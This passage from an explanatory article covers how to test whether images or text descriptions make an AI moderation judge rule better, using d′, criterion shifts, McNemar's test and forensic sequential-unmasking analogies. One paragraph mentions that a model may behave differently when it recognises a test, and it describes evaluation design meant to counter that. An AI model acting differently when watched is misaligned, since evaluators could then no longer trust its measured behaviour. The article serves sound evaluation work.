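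Errors by the panel limit the d′ that a test can measure. When people ruled on posts in Song and colleagues' test, they matched the official answers 88% to 90% of the time. If one in ten of the official answers were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, for a d′ of 2.56. The test could then never show the improvement to 2.69 in the table, however much the images helped.

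The edited pairs need a different calculation, because only the pairs with different rulings show an effect. Suppose the judge rules the same way on both versions in 420 of the 500 pairs, flags only the gory version in 60, and flags only the plain version in 20. The net shift is 40 pairs out of 500, or 8 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

(60 − 20)² ÷ (60 + 20) = 1,600 ÷ 80 = 20

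If gore made no difference, a value this high would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the shift is about 5 to 11 points. It would be wrong to count all 80 changes as effects of gore, because the 20 pairs that went the other way show that some rulings change for no good reason.

The engineer should also calculate d′ and c for each half of the pairs. Suppose 250 pairs break the rule and 250 are permitted, and gore raises hits from 195 to 215 and false alarms from 20 to 40. This is mainly a criterion shift, because c falls from 0.32 to −0.04 while d′ falls only from 2.18 to 2.07. If all 40 extra flags fell on permitted posts, gore would be making the judge worse at telling violations from permitted posts.

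### Why moving the cut-off fixes only one problem

If the judge gives each post a score from 0 to 100, the engineer can choose the score at which a post counts as a violation. The scores of permitted and rule-breaking posts overlap. Moving the cut-off changes how many posts of each kind count as violations, but not how much their scores overlap.

Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate for a given d′ at any false alarm rate: z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false alarm rate). This table shows the results if the engineer sets every cut-off to allow 80 false alarms. It includes a muddled judge that originally had 700 hits and 300 false alarms.

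| What the judge receives | d′ | Hits with 80 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 2.18 | 780 |
| Images, if they make it harsher | 2.12 | about 764 |
| Images, if they muddle it | 1.05 | about 361 |
| Images, if they add information | 2.69 | 900 |

Raising the cut-off makes the harsher judge almost identical to the one that reads descriptions. The muddled judge can reach the same false alarm rate only by missing most violations, because it now scores many permitted posts higher than many rule-breaking ones.

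These figures assume that both humps are bell curves of equal width, but real scores may not follow that pattern. With actual scores, the engineer can plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off. Helbling and colleagues did this to check that their models' errors were not just due to a badly placed cut-off. The engineer should also choose the cut-off on one set of posts and check it on another.

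If the judge gives only yes-or-no rulings, rewording its instructions is a rough substitute, since Gupta and Tanwisuth found that instructions mainly move the criterion. Changing the temperature is not a good substitute because, according to *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), it changes discriminability as well as the criterion.

As with vivid wording, a single cut-off can't fully correct a shift that affects only some posts. A cut-off high enough to protect gory news photographs would let through bloodless violations that the judge used to catch. The engineer would need to either set a separate cut-off for gory posts, perhaps using a simple classifier to identify them, or remove the gore from the judge's input.

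### What could spoil the results

A description can contain a verdict. "The soldier glorifies violence" does, while "the soldier gives a thumbs-up" leaves the judge to apply the policy. The judge may well follow the describer's verdict, because the judges that Cai and colleagues tested accepted more answers, right or wrong, when a plausible explanation came with them. To detect such verdicts, the engineer can have the judge rule on the same post under two policies, one that forbids celebrating an attack and one that allows it. Song and colleagues built their test from cases like this, in which the picture stays the same and the correct ruling changes with the policy. The engineer needs to run the test with the image as well as the description, because models often fail to change their ruling even when they see the picture. If the judge changes its ruling when given the image but not when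 given the description, the description probably contains a verdict.

A scoring program can mistake refusals for rulings. Suppose the judge flags 850 violations and 150 permitted posts, and refuses to answer for 50 of each. If the program counts refusals as flags, it will report 900 hits and 200 false alarms, with a c of −0.22. If it counts them as permissions, c will be 0.00. If it drops them, c will be −0.12, and the judge may look better than it is because the refused images were probably the hardest ones. The engineer should report refusals separately and compare versions using only the posts that the judge ruled on in every version. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated refusals from other responses, such as requests for clarification, using a model that saw only the response and not the instructions behind it. The same precaution would work here if the sorter doesn't know which version the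 judge received.

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Retouched wounds, invented account names and a set in which half the posts break the rule could reveal the test. This is worst when some versions reveal it more than others. For example, an edited photograph may look artificial while its description reads normally. The engineer can copy the format of real posts, mix in many ordinary ones and avoid images from public benchmarks, whose answers the model may have learned. Afterwards, the engineer can ask a fresh copy of the model to guess whether each item came from a test. If it guesses equally well for every version, the comparison between versions is probably still fair, though the model being tested may be less careful in real use.

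Each ruling also needs a new session, or it could depend on the order of the posts. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes such order effects, in which the same information in a different sequence changes a judgment. A less obvious mistake is to let a model describe an image and then judge the description in the same conversation. The image is still part of the model's input, so the engineer would be testing the image and description together but recording the result as a test of the description alone.

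Finally, the platform should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge, the describer or the policy. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, discriminability differed far more between models than between instructions, so a result for one judge is a poor guide to how another will perform. The platform should keep the posts and the panel's rulings private between tests. Most of the effort goes into those rulings, which the platform can reuse until the policy changes.

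### Ruling first and looking second

A platform can use both the description and the image by having the judge commit to a ruling on the description before seeing the image. This staged exposure is based on a procedure that forensic scientists use to protect their judgments from bias.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a fingerprint examiner who unconsciously lowers the threshold for declaring a match after seeing photographs of mutilated murder victims. The examiner doesn't need those photographs, so a laboratory can withhold them. The suspect's fingerprint can also cause bias, but the examiner has to see it. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain that the examiners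 compared the prints side by side without first analysing each alone, which probably encouraged them to reason backwards from Mayfield's print.

Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence in 2008. The examiner analyses the crime-scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards but must document the change. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) argues that this allows too much freedom, since documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. In its version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner also records a level of confidence at the start and can make only limited changes later. For example, an examiner who wants to change a confident judgment might need a colleague to review it blind.

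An AI judge can follow similar steps:

1. The judge reads the description, gives a ruling and states its confidence.
2. It sees the image and rules again. If it changes its ruling, it has to name a visible detail that the description left out.
3. The engineer adds that detail to the description and gives the new version to a fresh copy of the judge, which hasn't seen the image.

If the fresh copy also reaches the new ruling, the image probably supplied a useful fact, but if it reaches the old one, something else about the image may have changed the first judge's decision.

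The changed rulings are informative even without the third step. In the example with the harsher judge, hits rose from 780 to 900 and false alarms from 80 to 200. If those totals came from staged exposure and no ruling changed in the other direction, the judge would have changed 240 rulings to "violation" after seeing the images, and only half of those changes would have been right.

Linear sequential unmasking starts with the raw evidence, which weakens the analogy with forensic science. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends that jurors first hear a recording without its transcript, because the transcript can affect what they hear. By the same reasoning, an AI judge should see the image before reading somebody else's description of it. A later version of linear sequential unmasking ranks information by relevance, objectivity and power to bias. An image may be more objective than a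 description and also more biasing, so this ranking doesn't settle the order either, and the engineer should test both orders.

Some evidence also suggests that staging doesn't work on people. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, had 308 people, mostly without professional experience, use a standard scale to assess a convicted rapist's risk of reoffending. Some also received irrelevant information about the case, before or after using the scale. This information biased their final assessments, and receiving it later did not reduce the bias. The data were about six times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

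*Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), by the same researchers, responds to two critics who objected that irrelevant information should be left out, not delayed. The procedure does recommend leaving it out, but that doesn't help a platform when one picture contains both a relevant gesture and an irrelevant wound. The judge can't see the gesture later without also seeing the wound, so the experiment suggests that an early ruling may give little protection.

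An early ruling can also influence later ones too much. Kukucka (2022) cites a study in which forensic examiners checked a colleague's conclusion. Those who knew the conclusion disagreed with it 12.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for those who did not. The blind examiners' opinions were more independent, though not necessarily more accurate. An AI judge may also stick to its first ruling, so the engineer should compare its second ruling with that of a fresh copy that sees only the image.

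Even so, delaying the image is usually safer than never showing it. The pathologist who examined George Floyd's body chose not to watch the video of Floyd's arrest first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021) discuss this choice in a *Letter to the Editor* of a forensic science journal. They argue that the circumstances of a death in custody are essential to the investigation and should not be hidden from the pathologist at any stage.

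### When to withhold the image

Under a rule modelled on Rule 403 and *Old Chief*, the AI judge would receive the image unless its rulings in the experiment were clearly worse with the image than with the best description.

The engineer has to define "clearly worse" before seeing the results. The definition could require d′ to be lower with the image by more than the margin of error. Alternatively, the engineer could choose the best cut-off for each version, then estimate the total harm from its mistakes at the platform's real rate of violations. The second option is better if the platform can say how many wrongly removed posts are as bad as one missed violation.

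| Result | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| d′ is clearly higher with the image | The image, with the cut-off adjusted if necessary |
| d′ is about the same, but c differs | The image, with a new cut-off |
| d′ is highest with the image and description together | Both |
| d′ is about the same, but gore shifts rulings on the edited pairs | The image with a separate cut-off for gory posts, or a softened image if that removes the shift without lowering d′ |
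| d′ is clearly lower with the image, even alongside a description | The plain description or the checklist, whichever has the higher d′ |
| Vivid descriptions shift rulings as much as images do | Plain wording in any description, since withholding the image would not remove the problem |

Like Rule 403, this favours showing the image when the results are close. A test can only include the kinds of posts that somebody thought to collect. If people start signalling a boast with a new gesture, a judge that sees the image may notice it, but a judge that reads a description omitting the gesture has no sign that anything is missing.

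Lewis proposed reversing Rule 403 for prosecution evidence. There is a reasonable argument for a similar reversal when a mistaken ruling would seriously harm someone, such as by closing an account or leading to a police report. For these decisions, a platform could use images only if they clearly improve d′.

The answer may also differ between rules on the same platform. An image might help the AI judge decide whether an injury is real but make it worse at deciding whether the poster is boasting. A platform can run the test separately for each rule, though it can't weigh each picture individually as a trial judge does.
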